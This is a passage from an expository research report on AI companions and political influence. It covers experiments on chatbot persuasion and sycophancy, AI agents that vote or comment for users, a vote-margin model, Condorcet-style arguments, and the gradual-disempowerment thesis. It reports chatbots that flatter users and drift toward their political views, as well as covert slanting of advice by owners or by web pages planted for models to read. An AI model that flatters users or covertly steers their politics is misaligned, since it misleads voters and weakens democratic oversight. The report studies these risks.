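Both experiments tested warm wording from a chatbot that participants had just started using. The results are evidence against one simple explanation of steering, but they don't rule it out, because someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may respond differently.

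### Whose side the chatbot seems to be on

Attached users might accept more political advice because they believe the chatbot is on their side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the opposite belief by first telling some participants that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. ChatGPT then tried, in a three-round conversation, to change each participant's mind about a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves.

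The stronger version of this warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who read the stronger one. The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. It also cut the share of people who gave up their view completely from 34 to 22 percent.

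People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the others. If they had lost interest in the conversation, we would expect shorter replies.

The experiment is good evidence that people resist a chatbot when they think it favors their opponents. It is weaker evidence that they would accept more from a chatbot they think favors their own side, because no group read that ChatGPT favored their party. Even after the stronger warning, the chatbot kept almost three-quarters of its effect, so its arguments mattered more than which party people thought it favored.

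General trust seems to matter less than suspicion of a political motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warning worked differently on people who trusted AI more. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people trusted advice more when they thought a human rather than an AI had written it, but it didn't influence them more. Landes and colleagues had found the same with moral advice. So attachment could also increase trust without increasing deference.

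### When a trusted chatbot disagrees

To steer its users, a companion would sometimes have to disagree with them, which could make them trust it less. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person. One chatbot opposed whatever the participant argued, another supported it, and a third stayed balanced. Participants who used the opposing chatbot trusted it less but were more likely to change their opinions in the later discussion.

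Trust and influence can therefore move in opposite directions. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study. The other person may also have contributed to the change, since it happened during a conversation with them.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of a friend giving unwelcome advice. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose an issue that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position.

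Participants rated a conversation with a chatbot from their own party 0.80 points less satisfying on a five-point scale when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. They rated a conversation with a disagreeing chatbot from the other party 0.71 points below the same baseline, so sharing a party didn't make disagreement more pleasant. Participants were also less willing to discuss politics with the group that the chatbot represented. These measures aren't the same as trust, but a companion that made conversations less satisfying might lose users.

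Disagreement from someone on their own side had no detectable effect on participants' own positions. But it made them feel 2.3 points less warm toward their party, on a 100-point scale, and see its members' positions as further from their own. Most of the study's effects had disappeared a month later, though participants still saw their party's position as further from their own.

If people respond to companions in the same way, a companion that challenged a user's firm political view might weaken the relationship without changing the view. But party membership is a weak proxy for a personal bond, and participants exchanged at most four rounds of messages with the chatbot. A user who has talked with a companion for months might be more willing to trust it when they disagree.

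### Companions that agree

Companions may seldom challenge their users. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, and adapted most to users with extreme views.

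The Princeton experiment with real ChatGPT accounts found a much smaller tilt, perhaps because the simulated users held whole conversations, which give a chatbot more chances to adapt. A chatbot may also agree more when it knows more about the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models and found that personal information made them more emotionally affirming. Whether it also made their judgments less independent depended on their role.

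Cheng and colleagues measured how such agreement affects people. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. Those whose behavior was endorsed felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

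The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the endorsement hardened people's views and how much the criticism softened them.

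Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. The researchers call this dependence, but they measured intention after one conversation, not habitual use. The finding suggests how an attached user could come to trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them, without ever testing whether it is reliable.

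Steve Rathje and colleagues studied agreement on political issues in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, one that affirmed their view or one that questioned it, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

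Brief conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. The questioning chatbots had the opposite effect, but people preferred and chose to use the affirming ones. They also considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. Together with DiGiuseppe and Robison's results, this suggests that an agreeable companion would avoid the suspicion that makes a chatbot less persuasive, while one that tried to correct its user would be more likely to arouse it.

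In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only agreed or disagreed. People's opinions changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from validation. Attachment could therefore increase a chatbot's influence without making users more deferential. They would return for the validation and see more facts supporting their own side on each visit.

Not all the evidence points this way. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from a language model. The model flattered them and favored points that supported their initial leanings, but on average the advice still moved their choices away from those leanings. Most experts the researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. The advice may have had this effect because even a flattering adviser mentions some points the user hadn't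 considered. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made no difference to people's final beliefs.

These exceptions probably depend on how one-sided the chatbot is. Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to affirm people's views, while an ordinary assistant may flatter its user and still give some balance. Attachment is most likely to harden political views if the companion leaves out the other side's facts, regardless of its tone.

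### When the user has no view

Many people know little about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference, so they may have no opinion on it for a companion to confirm. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied whether an AI search tool gave people information for or against this system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected people's opinions, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

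This fits the earlier results on the Massachusetts ballot measure and defense spending. People seem to resist a chatbot mainly when they already have an opinion on the issue.

Attachment may add little to a chatbot's political influence if people already change their decisions after talking to one they have just met. The participants who read about Harborview had no earlier opinion of its flood barriers, and more than half of those who had approved the budget changed their decision, whether the assistant was warm or plain.

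In the ranked-choice voting experiment, people who already trusted AI were less affected by the biased information, while those who believed that machines are generally objective were more affected. In Kirk and colleagues' study, using a warm chatbot for a month made participants see it more as a friend and less as a tool. That could weaken their belief that its advice is objective, which is one reason to defer to it, but nobody has tested this.

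Of the three predictions, confirmation has the most direct experimental support, at least when the chatbot presents one side's facts, and steering against a firm view has the least support. The prediction that people defer where they have no view fits the evidence on unfamiliar issues well, but that evidence shows that chatbots influence people, not that attachment increases the influence.

Attachment may affect whom people ask for advice more than how they treat the advice. A voter with no opinion on the candidates for county judge could look for a newspaper's endorsement, ask a neighbor or leave that line blank. A voter who talks to a chatbot every evening will probably ask it, and may never hear a second opinion.

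## Letting software vote or speak for the citizen

In full delegation, a personal agent (an AI system that can act as well as answer questions) votes, comments on a proposed law or signs a petition in the user's name, and the user may not know that the question came up. A voter who only takes a chatbot's advice still has to fill in the ballot. No country is known to let software cast ballots in public elections, so the evidence comes from attempts to predict people's choices, from experiments, and from online platforms and organizations that set their own rules.

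### Augmented democracy

Someone who votes for a party votes for its whole program, including the parts they dislike. To avoid this, the researcher César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy in 2018, in which each citizen would have a software agent that could vote on individual proposals. The citizen would state some preferences, a model would predict the rest, and the system would count both.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had seen pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, and picked the one they preferred. The 67 proposals can form 2,211 pairs, and the average volunteer judged about 33 of them, so an agent would have to predict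 the volunteer's choices on the rest.

The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted choices made by the other half from each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. To count the results, the researchers gave each proposal a win rate:

win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair

A proposal that appeared in 40 pairs and won 30 of them would score 75 percent. Predicted choices count the same as real ones.

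### How accurate the predictions were

The best model, Meta's Llama 2, predicted 76.7 percent of individual choices correctly, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis that includes the study. Three other models were right about 70 percent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The researchers mainly compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-leaning people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-leaning volunteers had chosen one of Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The models also did better than chance when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction. A tougher baseline would be to guess that everyone prefers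 whichever proposal is more popular overall.

Even the best model was wrong about nearly one choice in four. Some models often changed their answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. All six were more accurate for left-leaning and college-educated volunteers, so agents like these would represent those citizens better than others.

The predictions also weren't very personal. The models had no data on the earlier choices of the people they were tested on, so they would have predicted identical votes for two left-leaning men of the same age, city and education.

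Predictions helped more with estimating totals. The win rates from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in the win rates from all 267. Adding a model's predicted choices for about 50 more volunteers raised that to about 75 percent. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

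Totals are easier to predict than individual choices because some errors cancel out, though errors that consistently go against one group don't. An accurate total is enough for a pollster, but a citizen whose agent votes the wrong way has been misrepresented even if someone else's agent makes the opposite mistake.

The models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may do better, although Llama 2 beat the newer Llama 3 in this test.

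### Little success for AI candidates

Some people say they would give AI political power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which a quarter favored letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In a study published in 2024, more than 60 percent of participants approved of a system that gave AI 25 percent of the say and politicians the rest. Neither result shows how many people would want their own agent to vote on their behalf.

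Candidates who promise to let AI make decisions have mostly done badly. In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, and promised to let AI determine policies from city data, according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018). The "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes that year and 516 in 2022. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller lost the 2024 mayoral primary after pledging to let a chatbot based on ChatGPT make many of the city's decisions. A small Japanese party that promises to leave policy to AI did win a town council seat that year.

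The most recent case is Gaitana IA, which appeared on Colombian ballots on 8 March 2026 as a candidate for Indigenous seats in Congress. *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026) reports that it received under 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of the total for the Indigenous seat. If it had won, two people would have held the seats. The software was supposed to organize citizens' proposals, and at least 100 people had to approve a decision.

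These defeats are weak evidence against personal agents, since little-known human candidates usually lose too. Most of the defeated candidates also offered one AI for everybody, whereas augmented democracy would give each citizen a separate agent.

### Agents that speak for absent people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with personal agents so far. In it, 746 people helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without discussion.

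Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They considered the first two about equally fair. But the people who spoke for themselves were talking only to AI. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". In almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing invented people, agents with instructions to write more or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four other models. Two citizens with equally strong views could therefore have unequal influence because of their software, regardless of who controls it.

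Participants who saw their agent as more humanlike were more inclined to prefer that it speak for them. The finding is only a correlation, and the participants had just met their agents, but it suggests that people attached to a chatbot may be more willing to let it represent them.

The public platform *Habermolt* comes closer to real delegation because its users are usually absent. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and regularly checks for discussions to join. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

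Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (the maximum is 1). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have filled gaps in their knowledge of their users with the language model's default view. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual.

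On Habermolt, agents with longer user profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions, so a companion with months of private conversations to draw on may not speak for its user any better. The quality of the information may matter more than the amount, since a chatbot can have plenty of information about someone's marriage and none about their views on zoning.

### Online organizations and public consultations

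AI agents already cast binding votes in some decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members use digital tokens to vote on spending and rules. Few members usually vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents on the UOMI Network vote on behalf of token holders, following preset rules. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a design whose final stage lets agents make the organization's decisions without human oversight.

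*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) argues for agents that vote when a member is on vacation, but warns that members who trust these agents too much may not notice when conditions change. For instance, a member might tell an agent to approve every marketing budget and not learn that the organization is running out of money.

In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent's simulated votes matched the outcomes of DAO proposals about 93 percent of the time. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what share of proposals passed. If 93 percent did, an agent that always voted yes would do just as well. Matching the outcome also doesn't show that an agent can represent a particular member, especially one who often disagrees with the majority.

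There appears to be no published trial in which personal agents answered a government's public consultation. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) notes that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures. Officials read public comments partly to learn how many people care about an issue and why, and personal agents would make that harder to judge. A thousand comments about a new road might come from a thousand people who had thought about it, or from agents whose users had never heard of it. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Voinea, 2026) warns that AI-powered agents can fabricate "synthetic majorities". Requiring proof of identity would stop one person from posing as many, but it wouldn't show whether each person had considered the question.

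### The case for delegating

Suppose a parliament votes 500 times a year and a citizen needs 20 minutes to form a view on each question. That adds up to about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Almost nobody would do this, and a system that required it would mostly represent people with spare time. An agent could use the answers from one long interview to vote hundreds of times on a citizen's behalf, so that a nurse who works nights would have as much say as a retired lawyer.

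Agents could also take part in decisions where citizens ordinarily can't. Anthis and colleagues suggest using them for technical questions that citizens would need training to answer, and for decisions that depend on confidential information from companies or governments.

Whether an error rate of one in four is acceptable depends on the alternative. It compares badly with the judgment of a citizen who has studied the question, but better with that of an elected representative who follows the party line, or with having no say at all. The argument for delegation is therefore most convincing for the many small decisions that citizens currently cannot influence.

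### What citizens could lose

A prediction of what someone would choose today may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. A model might correctly predict that a driver will oppose a new bus lane, even though the driver would have supported it after hearing from neighbors who depend on the bus. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this, because it would only predict the driver's first reaction more reliably.

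Some evidence suggests that discussion changes minds in this way, but being represented by an agent made only a small difference. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budget preferences shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of that shift could come from answering the same question twice. These participants were also present while their agents spoke, whereas a user who never sees the discussion cannot learn from it.

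Errors are also easy to miss. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on Habermolt had ever revised an opinion submitted in their name. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, despite weekly emails asking them to. Correcting the stored profile affects only future opinions, so users have to find and fix earlier ones individually, and they have more to check as the agent does more for them.

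The broadest objection is that citizens would get out of practice at judging public questions. John Stuart Mill argued in the 19th century that taking part in public affairs, for instance on a jury, teaches people to weigh interests other than their own. Someone who leaves every public question to an agent gets none of that training. They may also become worse at supervising the agent, because they need views of their own to notice when it misrepresents them.

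How much practice a citizen loses by delegating depends on what the agent replaces. Someone who used to spend an evening on the local ballot loses some by handing it over, but a person who has never had a say on fishing quotas loses none when an agent votes on them. No study appears to have followed people long enough to measure the loss. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a voting agent or vote for themselves for a year, then test how well each group could explain and defend a position on a new issue.

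### Tools that leave the decision to the user

Software can also make it easier for citizens to form an opinion while leaving the choice to them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* favors this approach, in which AI helps citizens express their views and understand each other's but doesn't speak for them.

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for laws and policies about AI. Users can search 3,653 documents, ask questions and open the passage each answer is based on. They can also choose a "lens" to have a bill explained from a particular viewpoint, such as a policymaker's or an ordinary civilian's.

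The researchers tested the system with 24 people aged 18 to 24, who explored a New York law on automated hiring tools and a North Carolina bill on health chatbots. For each, participants read the text alone for three minutes and used the AI for nine. The AI was then hidden while they explained it and suggested changes. Most of their suggestions were about practical matters, such as who would enforce the rules.

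Participants felt that their judgments were their own, but the follow-up questions the system suggested influenced what they considered. One participant clicked on a suggested question about the chatbot bill's 60-day rule for keeping data, noticed that the bill didn't require deletion afterwards, and later proposed clarifying this. The proposal was sensible, but the participant might never have made it without the suggested question. If the system had suggested a question about costs to businesses, the same person might have raised a different concern.

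The lenses involved a similar trade-off. They saved time, but some participants thought more for themselves without them. Citations increased trust even though people rarely opened them. One participant praised them as a way to cross-check, but then admitted they hadn't checked any.

The study had no group that worked entirely without AI, so it can't show how much the system changed people's conclusions. It does give a reason to doubt that a tool is neutral just because it leaves the decision to the user. Still, participants had to put their conclusions into their own words, which a user represented by an agent never has to do. One said they would choose their questions more deliberately if their voice had more impact on the decision. By Downs's reasoning, most voters have little incentive to take that care.

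## When individual deference would shift power

If one voter lets a chatbot choose a candidate for county judge, the effect on the county is too small to notice. Many such choices can change an election, but only if they change people's votes and most of the changes favor the same side. Whether they also shift power depends on who can steer the advice.

### A simple model of the margin

The margin is the winner's lead as a percentage of all votes. A rough model of how far chatbots could move it needs only three numbers:

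change in margin = 2 × share who ask × share of those who switch × net tilt

The share who ask is the proportion of voters who ask a chatbot whom to vote for. Those who switch vote for a different candidate than they would have without it. The net tilt is the share of switchers who move toward one candidate minus the share who move toward the other, so it is 1 if they all move toward the first candidate and 0 if they split evenly. The 2 is there because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

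Suppose that 15 percent of voters ask an AI companion how to vote, 5 percent of those switch candidates, and the net tilt, meaning the share of switchers who move to Candidate A minus the share who move to Candidate B, is 0.5. In an electorate of one million, 150,000 people ask and 7,500 switch, 5,625 of them to A and 1,875 to B. A gains a net 3,750 votes and B loses the same number, so the margin moves by 7,500 votes, or 0.75 percentage points.

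Most elections aren't close enough for that to matter, but some are. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by less than 0.75 points each, and if he had lost all three, he would have tied with Donald Trump in the Electoral College.

The inputs are assumptions. The 15 percent matches the share of American voters who told Change Research they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and fewer would ask it to choose. Nobody has measured the other two numbers in a real election. Changing them changes the answer a lot:

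| Scenario | Ask | Switch | Net tilt | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 15% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.75 points |
| Switches cancel out | 15% | 5% | 0 | None |
| Slight tilt | 15% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.15 points |
| Half of all voters ask | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Unfamiliar local race | 15% | 40% | 0.5 | 6 points |
| Software votes for the user | 15% | 25% | 0.5 | 3.75 points |

In the second row, 7,500 people still vote differently because of a chatbot, but the result stays the same. A two-party race may look similar if chatbots mostly lean toward users' existing views.

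The 40 percent for a local race is a guess, which assumes that people who know nothing about the candidates will follow almost any suggestion. The 25 percent in the last row is roughly the error rate of the best model in the Brazilian experiment on augmented democracy. That experiment compared policy proposals rather than candidates, so the row gives only a sense of scale.

Attachment to AI companions could increase the share of people who ask them for political advice, and perhaps the share who switch their votes, but it doesn't make the advice favor one side. If people across a country were devoted to chatbots that agreed with them, that would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't change the vote margin.

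The model also leaves out people who hear the advice secondhand. A user may repeat a chatbot's view of a candidate to a sister who has never used one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists "reduced human social influence" as a possible harm to society, meaning that AI accounts for a growing share of the influence on people, including through friends of friends. The idea is speculative, but if it is right, surveys of chatbot users could miss some of the effect.

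### Many voters, one adviser

The net shift in power depends largely on whether everyone who defers gets the same advice. A theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain why. It concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and a very large one is almost certain to.

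If 1,001 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. If 100 of them instead copy a single adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, those 100 are each right more often, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 70 percent.

This happens because the adviser now decides nearly every election. The other 901 voters favor the correct option by an average of 18 votes, give or take about 30. A block of 100 votes outweighs a lead that small, so the result matches the adviser's choice more than 99 percent of the time. When the adviser is wrong, the other voters outvote the block only about once in 300 elections.

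The damage comes from many people deferring to the same few advisers, not from deference alone. If each of the 100 people copied a different adviser, and each adviser was right 70 percent of the time with independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. With only five such advisers, each followed by 20 people, the majority would be right about 84 percent of the time.

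In a large electorate, an even smaller share of copied votes is enough. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a version of the theorem in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. A very large electorate is still almost certain to choose correctly, however bad the leader, as long as

π < Δp ÷ (Δp + 1)

Here Δp is how much more likely voters are to pick the correct option than a wrong one when they judge for themselves. For voters who are right 51 percent of the time, Δp is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and the limit is just under 2 percent. For voters who are right 55 percent of the time, the limit is about 9 percent. Suppose a million voters are each right 51 percent of the time, and 3 percent of them start copying an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time. The majority, which was almost certain to be right before, is now right only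 when the adviser is, or 70 percent of the time.

Such copying would also be nearly undetectable in the votes. Karge shows that when the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is π². Two percent copying therefore produces a correlation of 0.0004, where 1 means that the two people always vote alike.

These figures exaggerate what chatbots would change, because real voters have never been independent. A secret ballot keeps people from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that shared evidence, language and assumptions still make their votes correlated. If everyone relies on the same misleading news report, adding more voters doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

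Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* adds that a common influence such as an opinion leader doesn't by itself determine whether votes are independent. A town would lose a lot of variety if its residents began asking one dominant chatbot instead of fifty different neighbors, but it may be no worse off if the chatbot replaced one dominant television channel.

### When there is no right answer

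The theorem assumes that one option is correct, and many political questions don't obviously have a correct answer. For example, the choice between spending money on a new bridge or on hospitals depends on values as well as on facts, such as whether the bridge will carry the expected traffic. Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about values for a majority to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that often the problem is instead that the question is ambiguous. The question in a presidential election could be who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the right answer may differ.

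A majority can't be right or wrong about a question that has no right answer, but the adviser with 100 followers still decides nearly every vote among 1,001 people who are otherwise split almost evenly. The concern is then who decides, and it remains even if the adviser is wise and well-meaning.

This power depends on a close contest. If 60 percent of the other 901 voters supported one side, 100 copied votes for the opposite side would change the result only about once in 300 elections.

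### Who would gain

A tilt can help a party without giving anyone lasting power. Gemini recommended the AfD to German voters far more often than the congruence formula did, but there is no evidence that anyone intended this, and the party can't count on the next version to do the same. Lasting power would go to whoever could choose the direction of the tilt and change it when needed.

An AI company trains the model, writes its hidden instructions and can change them for every user at once. It also has political interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies have reason to oppose regulation that would cut their profits. Interfering in a presidential race would be risky, because journalists and researchers test chatbots heavily on it. A state ballot measure on data centers would attract less scrutiny, and fewer voters would have firm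 views on it.

A company might benefit from this power without using it. If politicians believed the company could make them lose a close race, they might treat it more gently, as many have treated newspaper owners. But a chatbot's slant is harder for the public to see than a newspaper's endorsement, because it is spread over millions of private conversations.

An owner's politics is a poor guide to a model's advice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that Elon Musk and his company xAI publicly described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". But in the Japanese election study, one version of Grok had among the strongest tendencies to recommend the Communist Party to left-leaning voters. Owners who want a particular slant still have to produce it, and their attempts may have unwanted side effects.

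**A government that controls the company.** Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which Jedlička considers consistent with China's binding rules on AI content. A government with that kind of control could benefit just by having a chatbot leave things out, for instance by describing the government's achievements fully and its scandals briefly. This seems more dangerous than a company slanting answers on its own, because the government may also be able to silence the researchers and journalists who would expose the slant.

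An outside manipulator, who controls neither the company nor the model, can still publish web pages for the model to read. In The Washington Post's test, many errors in chatbots' voter guides came from websites that appeared to be AI-written. A campaign or a foreign government could create such sites on purpose. Competition between companies offers little protection, since rival chatbots search much of the same web. In Japan, models from three companies leaned toward the same party. But the manipulator has much less control than an owner, and one update to how a model ranks its sources could undo months of work.

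An AI model can have a political leaning that nobody chose, but that alone doesn't give the model power in any useful sense. It would have power if it had goals that its advice served, or if people handed over so many decisions that no human could take them back.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose control to AI through ordinary decisions to use it because it is cheaper or better, without any AI system trying to take over.

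Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, and give two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to treat some people well. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why the systems serve human interests, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

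If AI does most of the work, states and companies will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one funded by oil instead of taxes, which can therefore give its citizens less attention. An automated police force would also have no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

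Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI companions in the cultural part of their argument. AI can offer endless patience and affection, which few people get from their friends, so companions could take over many of the roles of friends, advisers, therapists and partners. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have less influence over how beliefs and values develop, and that AI systems would get better at exploiting psychological weaknesses faster than society could learn to resist.

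Voters could use one system to correct another, for example by electing a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the problem to the state rather than solve it, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Influence between systems can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes.

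Sharma and colleagues suggest that the process might begin with individuals, who will compete with other people using AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. A campaign staffer might let a chatbot write policy papers that don't quite reflect the staffer's values, but finish them five times as fast as a colleague who works alone. If that staffer gets promoted, the campaign's policies will drift toward whatever the chatbot tends to write without anyone deciding that they should.

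Political deference would make all this worse, because voting is one of the main ways people correct the other systems. If AI also supplied voters' judgments, elections would reveal less about what citizens wanted. This could happen even if AI favored no party, so the margin model wouldn't detect it.

The argument is a chain of predictions, and the early steps have much more support than the later ones. Companies and governments clearly have reasons to adopt AI. Nobody has shown that this adoption would leave people permanently unable to change course, and the current evidence on individuals falls far short of showing it. Severe cases were rare in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed.

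### Replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, makes the best-known objection. The notes argue that the convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want, or end with a few humans holding power. If AI replaces workers, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are human. The heads of leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. Their guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misbehaving AI.

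This seems right as a criticism of the claim that everyone would lose power, but ordinary citizens would lose their influence either way.

As a remedy, the same notes propose that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. It could read every bill and warn its user about the ones that matter. But the agent would have to be loyal to the user rather than to the company that runs it, and users would still have to supervise it.

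Another reply is that a slow problem leaves time for a response. A coup may be over before anyone can organize against it, but people could watch gradual disempowerment develop, learn how it works and use AI to help fix it. This is a good reason not to treat every worrying trend as an emergency. But the reply assumes that people will keep the ability to recognize the problem and enough influence to act, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both to erode.

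*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. According to the paper, humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to give control to a better, well-meaning decision-maker could be a grave mistake. Enoch made a similar case for deferring to a friend with better moral judgment. But a friend can't stop someone from changing their mind later, whereas a society that had dismantled its own institutions might find the decision hard to reverse.

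It also matters whom the AI serves, because a system that faithfully follows a government department's instructions may still not do what citizens want. Someone can also keep formal authority after losing real power. For example, Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it.

Jedlička objects that the story leaves out people's reactions. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. A chatbot that seemed bossy could provoke what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom seems under threat. Countries also have different institutions and would adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sharp turns instead of a smooth decline, but doesn't predict that resistance would succeed.

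Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", mainly people whose jobs depend on AI, and suggests that attachment to AI systems could add public support. A companion could then affect politics without recommending a candidate, because someone who loved it might vote against any party that promised to restrict it.

### What works against a shift in power

Competition between AI companies should reduce the net tilt, since one model's leaning may offset another's. In the example with 1,001 voters, five independent advisers did much better than one. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the error rate when a very large number of models, each right 80 percent of the time, decide by majority vote. If their errors were independent, the rate would fall to practically zero. With the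 correlations measured between openly available models from different families, it would fall only to between 4 and 18 percent. Those models weren't giving voting advice, but many political chatbots also learn from similar text.

Voters could protect themselves by asking more than one chatbot. If three chatbots are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree 63 percent of the time, a sign that the question needs more thought. When all three agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time.

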